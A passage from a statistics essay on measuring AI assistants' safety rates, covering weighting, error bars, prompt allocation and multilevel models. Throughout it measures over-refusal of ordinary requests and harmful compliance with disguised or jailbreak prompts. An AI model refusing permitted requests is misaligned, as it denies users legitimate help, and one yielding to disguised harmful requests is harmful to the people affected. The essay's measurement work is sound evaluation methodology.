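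Generating new replies with each configuration and scoring them with a calibrated AI judge ranked 94% of pairs correctly. An evaluator who has real requests and permission to run the new assistant on them should likewise grade its replies directly instead of reweighting a test set.

### Adding a model that predicts the result

Sometimes the evaluator can compute embeddings of real requests but can't afford to grade replies to them. A prediction model trained on the test results can then estimate how likely the assistant is to fail on each request. Let m(x) be its prediction. A *doubly robust* estimate corrects the average prediction with the errors that the model makes on test prompts:

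estimate = average of m(x) over real requests + average of w(xᵢ) × (fᵢ − m(xᵢ)) over test prompts

PPI++ has a similar structure, but without the weights in the correction.

Suppose a model predicts that the assistant refuses 1% of ordinary requests and 5% of sensitive ones, where the measured rates are 0.5% and 8.0%. Over benign traffic the predictions average 1.10%. The prediction is 0.5 points too high for ordinary requests and 3 points too low for sensitive ones. With the correct traffic shares the correction is

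0.975 × (−0.5) + 0.025 × 3 = −0.41 points

and the estimate is 0.69%, even though the predictions were wrong. If the predictions had been right and the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged zero within each category, and no weights could have turned them into a bias. One of the two models can therefore be wrong without spoiling the result.

When both the weights and the predictions are wrong, the correction can make the estimate worse. If the evaluator used these predictions and gave every benign test prompt the same weight, the correction would be 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 3 = +1.6 points. The estimate would be 2.7%, much further from 0.69% than the uncorrected 1.10%.

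*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to people's ratings of chatbot replies. The raters and conversations in a study may differ from the eventual users and their conversations. The weights correct for these differences and for raters who drop out. The prediction model uses *persona ratings*, which come from a language model told to rate as a person of a certain age, sex and so on would.

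One experiment used 1,000 conversations from the PRISM dataset. The starting sample came from users asked to discuss controversial subjects, and the target was conversations without such guidance. GPT-5 provided the ratings in place of humans. The other experiment used 300 conversations from the DICES dataset, which humans had rated for harmfulness. The table shows the average error of the estimates and how often a 95% interval contained the true value.

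| Method | Miss, PRISM (scale 1–100) | Interval correct | Miss, DICES (scale 1–4) | Interval correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weights alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Predictions alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Doubly robust | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Using weights alone was worse than not correcting at all, and in PRISM it was worse by a factor of twenty. One likely reason is that Guerdan and colleagues divide by the number of ratings rather than the sum of the weights. If the weights averaged two thirds instead of 1, a true mean of 75 would be estimated as 50. This matters much less in the doubly robust estimate, because its weights multiply only the prediction errors.

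The combined method did clearly better than either part alone. But these averages relied on artificial persona ratings, which Guerdan and colleagues made by adding controlled errors to the ratings they were trying to recover. In a separate test on DICES with persona ratings from real models, the method's intervals still contained the true value more often than those of its closest competitor.

Poor overlap between test prompts and deployment traffic limits this method too. *OTROPE* (2026) describes how most test prompts then get weights near zero, so the correction almost vanishes. The estimate depends almost entirely on the predictions, which nobody has checked on the kinds of request that the test prompts miss.

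### When categories are the better choice

The suite's four category weights fit in a short table. A hospital that disagrees with the 2.5% share for sensitive requests can substitute its own figure and recompute the rate in a minute. It couldn't do the same with 1,000 weights from a classifier trained on private conversations, and the operator probably couldn't publish the classifier or the conversations. The weights would also change whenever the operator retrained the classifier or switched to a new embedding model, so the rate could change between releases even if the assistant and its users didn't.

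Categories therefore seem the better default for published safety rates. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the preferred approach, where feasible, is also to reweight a benchmark's subject scores by how much users encounter each subject. Weighting individual prompts makes more sense inside a company that has a large test set, a recent traffic sample and reason to think that failure rates vary a lot within its categories.

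The company can also combine category weights with the classifier by keeping each category's total weight at its traffic share and using the classifier only to divide that weight among the category's prompts. In the suite's sensitive category, a good classifier would give the medical prompts about a quarter of the weight of the others, which would have the same effect as splitting the category by hand. An analyst who read the prompts that had lost weight would notice that nearly all were medical. The company could then make "medical" its own category and publish its share and refusal rate without publishing the classifier's weights.

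## Error bars when categories hold few prompts

A failure rate measured on few prompts is uncertain, and the traffic weights determine how much of that uncertainty reaches the overall rate.

### The variance of a weighted rate

Score each prompt 1 if the assistant fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. If the true failure rate in category k is pₖ, one score has a variance of pₖ(1 − pₖ), and the average of nₖ independent scores has a variance of pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ. Multiplying that average by the weight Wₖ multiplies its variance by Wₖ². Different categories use different prompts, so their variances add up:

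variance of the weighted rate = Σ Wₖ² × pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ

Evaluators don't know pₖ, so they use the measured rate rₖ in its place. The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, the typical size of the error that comes from having a limited number of prompts. (The formula treats the weights as exact, so any error in them comes on top.)

The table applies the formula to the suite, in failures per 100,000 requests.

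| Category | Expected failures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 485 refused | 483.8 |
| Sensitive but benign | 200 refused | 39.2 |
| Plainly harmful | 13.5 fulfilled | 3.8 |
| Harmful and disguised | 10 fulfilled | 2.0 |

The estimated totals are 23.5 harmful replies and 685 wrongful refusals. Adding the categories' squared standard errors and taking the square root gives standard errors of 4.3 and 485. The harmful-compliance rate is 4.7% plus or minus 0.87 percentage points, which is fairly precise, and the over-refusal rate is 0.69% plus or minus 0.49 points. One category with 200 prompts has 97% of the weight and accounts for more than 99% of the variance in the refusal count, so testing another 300 sensitive prompts would hardly improve the over-refusal estimate.

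Errors this large also affect comparisons between models. The rival model's over-refusal rate was 1.59%, with a standard error of 0.84 points, so the 0.90-point difference between the models has a standard error of 0.97 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models prompt by prompt when both have answered the same prompts, because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. If the ordinary prompt that the first assistant refused was also among the three that the rival refused, the standard error drops to about 0.7 points, but the difference could still easily be due to chance.

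### Effective sample size

Analysts often summarise the cost of uneven weights with a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of prompt i. The benign half of the suite has 200 prompts with a weight of 4.85 and 300 with a weight of 0.083. The weights add up to 995 and their squares to about 4,707, so the 500 prompts count as 995² / 4,707, or about 210. The ratio of the two sample sizes, 500 / 210 = 2.4, is the *design effect*, the factor by which uneven weights increase the variance.

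Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it is right when results vary equally in every category. Here, a score in the sensitive category, which has an 8% failure rate, has about 15 times the variance of a score in the ordinary one. With 210 equally weighted prompts and a rate of 0.69%, the standard error would be 0.57 points, but the stratified formula gives 0.49. The evaluators would need about 287 requests drawn at random from benign traffic to get a standard error of 0.49 points.

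For the harmful half, Kish's formula gives the 500 prompts an effective sample size of 471, but they provide as much precision as about 598 random harmful requests. The builders put extra prompts into the disguised category, where results vary most, and this gained more precision than the uneven weights lost. Kish's formula can also overestimate the effective sample size. Suppose two categories have equal traffic, but one has only 20 prompts and a 50% failure rate, while the other has 180 prompts and a 1% failure rate. The formula gives 72, but the correct number is about 60.

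Computing the variance category by category is therefore better for a published rate. Kish's number is still useful as a quick warning before the test is run, when the weights are known but the failure rates aren't.

Smoothing the weights can raise Kish's number, but Landesberg and Narayan prove a lower limit on the standard error of a weighted estimate that holds however evenly the weights are spread. In its simplest form, a kind of request with a share α of the target traffic and a share β of n test results contributes an error of at least

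σ × α / √(β × n)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. Ordinary requests are 97.5% of benign traffic and 40% of the 500 benign prompts, and σ is 0.0705, so the limit is 0.49 points. Only more ordinary prompts can lower it.

### When a category has no failures

If the assistant had refused none of the 200 ordinary prompts, the measured rate for that category would be zero, and so would its estimated variance. The formula would then give 200 wrongful refusals per 100,000 requests with a standard error of 39. The estimate would look far more precise than before, even though the evaluators had tested the same number of prompts.

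A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced no failures. If a model refuses a share p of ordinary requests, the probability that it refuses none of 200 is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 1.49%, which is the 95% upper bound. The *rule of three* approximates this bound as 3 divided by the number of prompts, which here is 3 / 200 = 1.5%.

Ordinary requests make up 97% of traffic, so a refusal rate of 1.49% on them means about 1,440 refusals per 100,000 requests. The evaluators could therefore see no refusals on the ordinary prompts even if the true number were more than twice the original estimate of 685. To show that the assistant refuses fewer than one ordinary request in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 ordinary prompts without a refusal.

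Finding zero harmful replies matters much less in a category with little traffic. If the assistant had fulfilled none of the 100 disguised requests, the upper bound for that category would be about 3%, but that is only 1.5 harmful replies per 100,000 requests across all traffic.

### Four intervals for one small category

The usual 95% interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the *central limit theorem*, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. The interval works poorly for rare failures. For the one refusal in 200, it runs from −0.48% to 1.48%, even though a refusal rate can't be negative.

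Three other intervals avoid this. The *Wilson interval* contains every possible rate within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error computed from the possible rate instead of the measured one. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* excludes a rate only if, at that rate, a result at least as extreme as the observed one would have a probability below 2.5%. The *Jeffreys interval* is Bayesian and covers the middle 95% of a Beta distribution over rates between 0 and 1, whose two parameters are the number of failures plus a half and the number of successes plus a half.

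| Method | 1 refused of 200 | Refusals per 100,000 requests | 0 refused of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.48% to 1.48% | −460 to 1,430 | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.09% to 2.78% | 90 to 2,690 | 0% to 1.88% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.01% to 2.75% | 10 to 2,670 | 0% to 1.83% |
| Jeffreys | 0.05% to 2.31% | 50 to 2,240 | 0% to 1.25% |

(The upper limits for zero refusals differ from the earlier 1.49% partly because these intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side, instead of 5% on one.)

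The three better methods give somewhat different results, but their upper limits are all well above the normal interval's. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such methods in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, using simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide in practice.

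Their simulation drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, and rare failures are a harder case. If the assistant's true refusal rate on ordinary requests is 0.5%, it refuses none of 200 prompts about 37% of the time. The normal interval then shrinks to a single point at zero and misses the true rate, so the "95%" interval would contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

### Combining categories into one interval

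Simulation is the easiest way to combine the uncertainty from small categories. The evaluator draws a failure rate from each category's Beta distribution, multiplies each rate by the category's traffic weight, adds the results, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the totals is the 95% interval. Bowyer and colleagues use the same technique for the difference between two models, and it works equally well for a weighted sum.

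With the Jeffreys parameters, the interval for wrongful refusals runs from about 250 to 2,450 per 100,000, or 0.25% to 2.5% of benign requests. The interval for harmful replies runs from about 16 to 34, close to the normal interval of 15 to 32. The normal formula is good enough for harmful replies because each harmful category had at least a dozen failures.

With so few ordinary refusals, the choice of starting assumption matters. Bowyer and colleagues add 1, rather than a half, to both the failures and the successes, which treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. That raises the upper limit for refusals from 2,450 to about 2,870. An evaluator should state which version they used. A multilevel model, which shares information between similar categories, is a more principled way to handle sparse categories.

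Another method needs only a pocket calculator. For each category, you multiply the distance from the measured rate to its Wilson upper limit by the category's weight. You then square these products, add them, take the square root, and add the result to the weighted rate to get the upper limit. Doing the same with the Wilson lower limits, but subtracting the result, gives the lower limit. The resulting interval runs from about 280 to 2,900 refusals.

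### Dividing prompts among categories

Before writing any prompts, the builders can choose the numbers that make the standard error as small as possible. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the solution in 1934. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a short derivation. The variance has the form Σ aₖ / nₖ, where aₖ = Wₖ² × pₖ(1 − pₖ), and the nₖ must add up to a fixed total. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition, setting the derivative for each category to zero gives

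−aₖ / nₖ² + λ = 0

so nₖ is proportional to √aₖ, or

nₖ ∝ Wₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ))

A category should therefore get more prompts if it has more traffic or more variable results. If the builder knows nothing about the variability, applying the same derivation to a worst-case error bound gives each category prompts in proportion to its traffic.

The product is 0.975 × 0.0705 = 0.0688 for the suite's ordinary prompts and 0.025 × 0.271 = 0.0068 for its sensitive prompts. *Neyman allocation* would therefore divide the 500 benign prompts into about 455 ordinary and 45 sensitive ones.

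| Ordinary / sensitive prompts | Standard error of over-refusal rate | Standard error within the sensitive category |
|---|---|---|
| 200 / 300 (the suite) | 0.49 points | 1.6 points |
| 350 / 150 | 0.37 points | 2.2 points |
| 455 / 45 (Neyman) | 0.34 points | 4.0 points |
| 487 / 13 (proportional) | 0.36 points | 7.5 points |

The builders wrote 400 plainly harmful prompts and 100 disguised ones for the suite's harmful half, which is close to the best split of 397 and 103.

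Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, describe the same optimum one prompt at a time. Adding a prompt to a category that already has n of them lowers the variance by

Wₖ² × pₖ(1 − pₖ) / [n(n + 1)]

Adding one ordinary prompt to the suite as built would lower the variance about 230 times as much as adding one sensitive prompt. A builder who always adds the next prompt to the category where it lowers the variance most ends up with Neyman's allocation.

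### Rare failures need a minimum

Neyman allocation makes the average more precise, but it is poorly suited to finding failures in a dangerous category with little traffic. If the builders divided all 1,000 prompts to get the most precise estimate of failures of any kind, they would write about 898 ordinary prompts, 89 sensitive, 10 plainly harmful and 3 disguised. Suppose a certain trick works in 1% of disguised requests. The suite's 100 disguised prompts have a 63% chance of revealing it, compared with 3% for three prompts.

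Morikawa and colleagues recommend a minimum number of prompts per category for this reason, along with reporting how many each one received. Developers can choose the minimum based on the failures they most want to catch. If the true failure rate is 1 in 50, about 150 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With that minimum, the benign half would have 350 ordinary and 150 sensitive prompts, three times as many sensitive prompts as in the optimal allocation. The standard error would be 0.37 points instead of the optimal 0.34, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

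Morikawa and colleagues note that when categories differ in cost per item, the best allocation divides each category's share by the square root of that cost. Ordinary prompts are cheap to write and their refusals are easy to recognise, so the builders may not need to cut any hard prompts. Adding 2,000 ordinary prompts to the existing suite would lower the standard error to about 0.15 points if the refusal rate stayed at 0.5%.

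### Failure rates guessed from a pilot

Neyman's formula requires the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. Builders can estimate them from an earlier model or a small pilot, but if a category has no failures in the pilot, its estimated variability is zero and the formula assigns it no further prompts. For an ordinary category with a 0.5% failure rate, this would happen in 37% of pilots with 200 prompts in that category.

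Morikawa and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes in a simulated test with five categories and failure rates from 2% to 35%. When they estimated the variability from a small pilot and allocated the remaining labels accordingly, the mean squared error was 4 to 38 times that of the best allocation, depending on the budget. Giving every category the same number of labels was only 36% to 49% worse than the best allocation.

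The paper's own method, TS-Neyman, allows for uncertainty about the variability. Before each new label, it draws a plausible variance for every category, with draws that vary more where there is little data. It then picks the category where a label would help most if those variances were correct. Its error stayed within about 15% of the best, and within about 8% in a replay on real online comments, where the task was to estimate a classifier's error rate.

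Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler safeguard in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. They estimate each category's variability from a smaller model's answers and add a constant of 0.75 before applying the formula, so no category's share can fall to zero. On academic and image-based tests, their method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with drawing questions at random. But the true variability of a pass-or-fail result can't exceed 0.5, so the constant affects the allocation more than the variability does. For the suite's benign prompts, this rule would give about 484 ordinary and 16 sensitive prompts, which is nearly proportional to traffic. The rule protects a large category with a low failure rate, but a small category still needs its own minimum number of prompts.

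### Prompts written from templates

All the standard errors so far assume that prompts are independent, but test builders often write a few templates and vary the details. If a fictional frame gets past the assistant's safeguards with one crime in it, it will probably get past them with another, so ten versions of it provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

For templates with m versions each, the design effect is

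1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance that comes from differences between templates. Suppose the 100 disguised prompts are ten versions each of ten templates, with a ρ of 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 100 prompts count as about 18. The standard error of that category's 20% failure rate rises from 4.0 to 9.4 points, and the standard error of the harmful count rises from 4.3 to 6.1 per 100,000.

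Real correlations can be higher. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by varying the details in templates. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in a small model's success. Scores from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem had its own template, but 9.2 points with ten versions of each of ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates stayed the same width, and the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

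Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which add a term for every pair of results from the same group. They were three times as large as ordinary standard errors on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and nearly twice as large on MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in several languages. A safety suite that translates each harmful prompt has the same structure as MGSM, so each prompt and its translations should count as one group.

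The correction is unreliable with few groups, because a handful of templates is too few to estimate how much templates vary. In Qiu's test with ten templates, resampling whole templates gave intervals that contained the true value 85% of the time instead of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors were too small in small samples, and got the right coverage only from a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate. Qiu instead estimated ρ beforehand from other questions and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly. For single-attempt scores, the widened intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time. Evaluators could likewise estimate ρ from an older assistant's results, provided that it fails in similar ways to the one being tested.

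Evaluators should estimate ρ within each category. The weights in a post-stratified rate already fix the mix of categories, so a ρ that includes differences between categories would make the error bars too wide. Qiu showed the problem with MATH-500, a maths test that has no shared templates. Treating each combination of subject and difficulty as a group gave a ρ of 0.40, which would normally suggest strong clustering, but it came only from changes in the mix of questions from one draw to the next. Fixing the mix removed the apparent clustering.

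### Several replies to each prompt

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an assistant may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Sampling K replies to each prompt averages out this randomness. Miller separates it from the variation between prompts:

variance of a category's rate = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n

Sampling more replies per prompt reduces only the variance among replies to the same prompt. Suppose the evaluators sample five replies to each of the 300 sensitive prompts. If they treated the 1,500 replies as independent, they would calculate that the standard error of the 8% refusal rate drops from 1.6 to 0.7 percentage points. If three quarters of the variance is between prompts, the standard error actually drops only to 1.4 points.

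Three quarters is realistic for at least one kind of test. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, and the median model had an intraclass correlation of 0.74. About 80% of the time, a model solved a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most erratic one. Treating all runs as independent made intervals about half as wide as they should be for conclusions about new problems.

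Refusals may behave differently. In the ordinary category, it matters a lot whether the assistant always refuses the one prompt it refused or refuses any ordinary prompt about once in 200 tries. In the second case, running the same prompt again is as informative as running a new one. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem are enough to roughly estimate the two variances, so a small pilot could show which case holds.

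They also give a formula for the most economical number of replies:

K = √[(variance within a prompt / variance between prompts) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a reply)]

With the measured ratios, it is worth sampling about four replies to a prompt that costs as much as 50 replies. For cheap, ordinary prompts, it is usually better to use more prompts with one reply each.

Evaluators can also remove most of the randomness by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Miller advises against this. An assistant that refuses a prompt 30% of the time at its normal setting may never refuse it at temperature zero, so the test would measure different behavior from what users see.

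Some variation doesn't shrink with more prompts or replies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points to the wording of instructions and the choice of grading model. In its simulations, intervals that ignored these choices contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around a shifted estimate. If one grader counts hedged answers about painkillers as refusals and another doesn't, their refusal rates will differ but have the same small standard error. Evaluators can measure that difference by grading a sample of replies with both graders.

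## Sharing information between sparse categories with a multilevel model

Suppose the builders want to know how the assistant handles harmful requests for every combination of 12 policy areas, 10 languages and 3 levels of difficulty (say a plain request, one with a cover story and one with a jailbreak). That makes 360 cells. The suite's 500 harmful prompts would average fewer than two per cell, and putting 20 in each would take 7,200.

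Published test sets also have sparse categories. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, many subcategories contain between one and five harmful behaviours, and the privacy and property category contains only one. For one model, attacks involving that behaviour succeeded 27.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% across the 103 behaviours in "harm and misuse". The model may be weak on privacy in general, or just on that one behaviour.

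*Multilevel regression with post-stratification* estimates each cell's rate partly from the cell's own results and partly from related cells, then weights these estimates by each cell's share of traffic. This is a compromise between using each cell's own rate, which is very noisy, and giving every cell the same rate, which ignores real differences. Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little introduced the method in 1997, in *Poststratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, and applied it to American pre-election polls divided by state and demographic group.

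### Shrinkage in one cell

Take a cell with 20 prompts. Before seeing the results, the evaluator expects a failure rate of about 5%, and is as confident of this as if 20 earlier prompts had produced one failure. Combining this prior with the results gives

estimate = (prior prompts × prior rate + failures) / (prior prompts + prompts)

If the assistant fails on none of the 20 prompts, the estimate is 1/40, or 2.5%. If it fails on five, the estimate is 6/40, or 15%, instead of 25%. Both estimates are halfway between the raw rate and 5%, because the prior has the same weight as the data. With 50 failures in 200 prompts, the estimate would be 23.2%, close to the raw rate of 25%. Statisticians call this adjustment toward the prior *shrinkage*, or *partial pooling*.

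We can estimate how strong the prior should be from the other cells. If every 20-prompt cell had a true rate of 5%, chance alone would give the measured rates a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. Suppose the measured rates have a standard deviation of 6.7 points instead. Subtracting the variances and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for the true rates. For a Beta prior with mean μ and the weight of m prompts, the variance between cells is μ(1 − μ)/(m + 1), so 4.6 points corresponds to an m of roughly 20. If the measured rates varied no more than chance predicts, the estimate for every cell would be the average rate.

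With few cells, m is uncertain. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lets the evaluator give ranges for the prior's settings and reports the resulting range of answers. In the example, if m could be anywhere from 10 to 40 prompts, the estimated failure rate for the cell with five failures would range from 18.3% at m = 10 to 11.7% at m = 40.

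### A model for all 360 cells

A cell in Zulu probably has more in common with other Zulu cells than with the average cell. The usual model allows for this by adding up effects on the log-odds scale:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + area + language + difficulty

Here p is the failure rate in one cell and b sets the overall level. Each of the 12 areas, 10 languages and 3 levels has its own effect, and the effects on each axis follow a normal distribution:

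area ~ Normal(0, s₁), language ~ Normal(0, s₂), difficulty ~ Normal(0, s₃)

The model describes 360 rates with 26 numbers and three spreads, and it estimates the spreads from the data. If languages differ little, the estimated s₂ is small and the language effects shrink towards zero. Without the normal distributions, adding a constant to every area effect and subtracting it from every language effect would fit the data equally well, a problem that Stan's *Multilevel regression and poststratification* describes.

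The evaluator supplies the number of prompts and failures in each cell, and each cell's traffic share. An operator that knows only the totals for each axis can estimate the shares by raking. The software returns thousands of plausible sets of 360 failure rates, including rates for cells with no prompts. Weighting each set by the traffic shares gives the overall rate and its interval, as in the earlier simulation with Beta distributions.

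The suite has few enough harmful prompts that we can show the idea by hand. We split them by language and disguise, as in the raking example, and suppose the builders had written no disguised prompts in other languages.

| Cell | Failures | Rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, English | 8 of 320 | 2.5% | −3.664 |
| Plain, other languages | 4 of 80 | 5.0% | −2.944 |
| Disguised, English | 9 of 60 | 15.0% | −1.735 |
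| Disguised, other languages | not tested | ? | ? |

For plain requests, switching from English to another language adds 0.72 to the log-odds of failure. Adding the same amount for disguised requests gives log-odds of −1.015, which predicts a failure rate of 26.6% for disguised requests in other languages. A full model would also shrink the language effect. The 40 prompts that the builders wrote for this cell had a failure rate of 27.5%. With the traffic from the raking example (about 281, 169, 19 and 31 requests per 100,000), the total is 26.6 harmful replies instead of 26.8.

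The prediction is accurate because the invented rates are almost perfectly additive on this scale. If the assistant fulfilled 60% of disguised requests in other languages, the true total would be about 37, and we could not tell this from the three tested cells.

### Merging cells by hand

The builders could instead merge the untested cell with disguised English requests. The untested cell would then get a rate of 15%, and the total would fall to 23.0, because merging ignores the assistant's poorer performance in other languages. Merging two tested cells also hides the difference between them. If one had 0 failures in 20 prompts and the other had 5 in 20, both would get 12.5%, whereas the prior above gave them 2.5% and 15%.

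Anyone can check a table of merged categories with a calculator, but a multilevel model needs software and someone who can recognize a bad fit. With only a few well-filled categories, the model would change little, so merging seems the better choice. The model is more useful when there are dozens of sparse cells and no obvious way to group them.

### Tests against known results

Elections are a good test of the method because each state's true result becomes known. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, applied it to polls from the 1988 and 1992 American elections. It estimated the state results more accurately than the models that political scientists more commonly used. In 2012, researchers tried it on a poll of Xbox users, 93% of whom were male, compared with 47% of the electorate. The adjusted estimates agreed with those from large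 representative polls. In Britain's 2017 election, the polling firm YouGov used it to predict the winner correctly in 93% of constituencies.

The Xbox result is encouraging for test suites that differ greatly from deployment traffic, but the Xbox respondents were real voters, whereas test prompts are often invented. Pollsters can also use information about each state, such as its vote in the previous election, which substantially improves estimates for states with few respondents. An evaluator could use the previous AI model's failure rate in each cell in the same way.

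A badly chosen model can produce 95% intervals that contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. In a simulation in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020), the 95% intervals from one version of the model contained the true value 92% to 96% of the time in every age group. The intervals from another version contained it only 68% of the time for the whole population and 46% of the time for people aged 55 to 64.

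Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) ran a comparable test on language models in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They treated a model's accuracy on all of a large benchmark's questions about a topic as the true value, then tried to estimate it from small samples. They compared three estimates: the topic's sample average, a regression prediction based on other topics, and a weighted combination of the two. The table shows mean squared error relative to that of the sample average, for the median dataset.

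| Questions per topic | Regression alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The combination helped most in small samples, as expected, though the gains were modest. But on text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, its error was 60% higher than that of the plain averages.

### Multilevel models in recent AI evaluations

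The UK AI Security Institute has published a software package for such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated accuracy was 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all the questions would give about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, while the multilevel model's overall estimate was about 65%, midway between the two accuracies. Neither number is a forecast for a particular product, so evaluators still need the post-stratification step. If 90% of a product's requests were for coding, for example, the traffic-weighted accuracy would be about 51%.

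Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do include that step. They tested four models on the same four benchmarks, two on coding and two on reasoning. Their method shares information between benchmarks in the same domain but not between domains, then weights the results by an "operational profile", the software-engineering term for a request mix. They had no real usage data, so they made the weights proportional to each benchmark's size, and they say that such stand-ins aren't suitable for real deployments.

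In its *New Report* (2026), NIST fitted multilevel models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The multilevel models gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods, with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions about the data.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared multilevel models with three other methods, including the cluster bootstrap. The multilevel estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data on a test of AI agents. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates were more accurate, because a prior makes estimates more stable even when the prior is wrong.

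Other studies use these models to handle repeated measurements. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) studied attacks on eight model releases and gave each prompt and each participant its own effect. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) also gave each prompt its own effect, because it ran the same prompts under several conditions. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates the randomness of repeated runs from differences between tasks. The evaluation tool in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses a frequentist approach rather than a Bayesian one, although one of the intervals it recommends favours Bayesian methods.

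### When one category really is bad

The main objection to shrinkage is that it can hide the one category where a model is dangerous. If the assistant's true failure rate in a 20-prompt cell is 25%, the prior above gives an estimate of 15% on average. The argument for shrinking anyway is that high observed rates are often luck. If all 360 cells had 20 prompts and a true rate of 5%, about one would show five or more failures by chance. But missing a dangerous category is usually much worse than retesting a safe one.

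Fogliato and colleagues advise against using their method when only some groups matter, because it minimises the average error over all groups. Its 95% intervals also achieve that coverage only on average across groups, so those for unusual groups could miss the true value much more than 5% of the time.

The choice of prior can make this worse. In its coding and reasoning example, *HiBayES* uses a prior that gives a 68% chance that the spread between domains is below 0.1 on the log-odds scale. Around an average failure rate of 5%, a spread of 0.1 would put nearly all cells between 4.1% and 6.0%. More than a thousand answers per domain could override this prior, but 20 prompts could not. Evaluators with sparse cells should use a much wider prior.

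A multilevel model can also include *interaction terms*, such as a separate effect for each pair of policy area and language, so that self-harm requests in Zulu can differ from what the two separate effects predict. Such interactions seem to occur in practice. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* found that the effect of an attack's modality differed between AI models. Gelman warns that large numbers of interactions can make ordinary regression adjustments highly variable, so a multilevel model shrinks these terms too. With 120 pairs and 500 prompts, each pair has about four prompts on average, and the term for a pair with an unusually high failure rate may shrink almost to zero.

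Another safeguard is to fit the model to four fifths of the prompts and predict the failures in the rest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used a similar check, leave-one-out cross-validation, to choose a model that shared information across five laboratory tasks. An average score over all held-out prompts is a weak check, because a three-prompt cell hardly affects it and the average follows the test mix instead of the traffic. *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) in a multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) workflow: A cautionary tale* (2022) also urges caution about this kind of check. Comparing predicted and actual failures for each language and policy area is more informative, but it still provides little information about any single cell.

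Evaluators should therefore publish the raw counts next to the fitted rates. A reader who sees "2 failures in 3 prompts, fitted rate 13%" can tell that the cell needs more testing. Evaluators can also publish the probability that each rate exceeds some limit. The cell with five failures in 20 has a fitted rate of 15% and an 81% chance that its true rate is above 10%, which is enough reason to investigate.

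None of this helps when a bad cell happens to produce no failures. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical questions, found that GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions over nine languages, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. Those two languages account for 14 of its 16 refusals. With 400 answers per language, a prior equivalent to 20 prompts would hardly change the Zulu rate. With 20 answers, a 2.0% refusal rate would produce no refusals two times out of three, and neither the raw counts nor the model would reveal the problem. The minimum number of prompts recommended earlier for dangerous categories is still the best protection.

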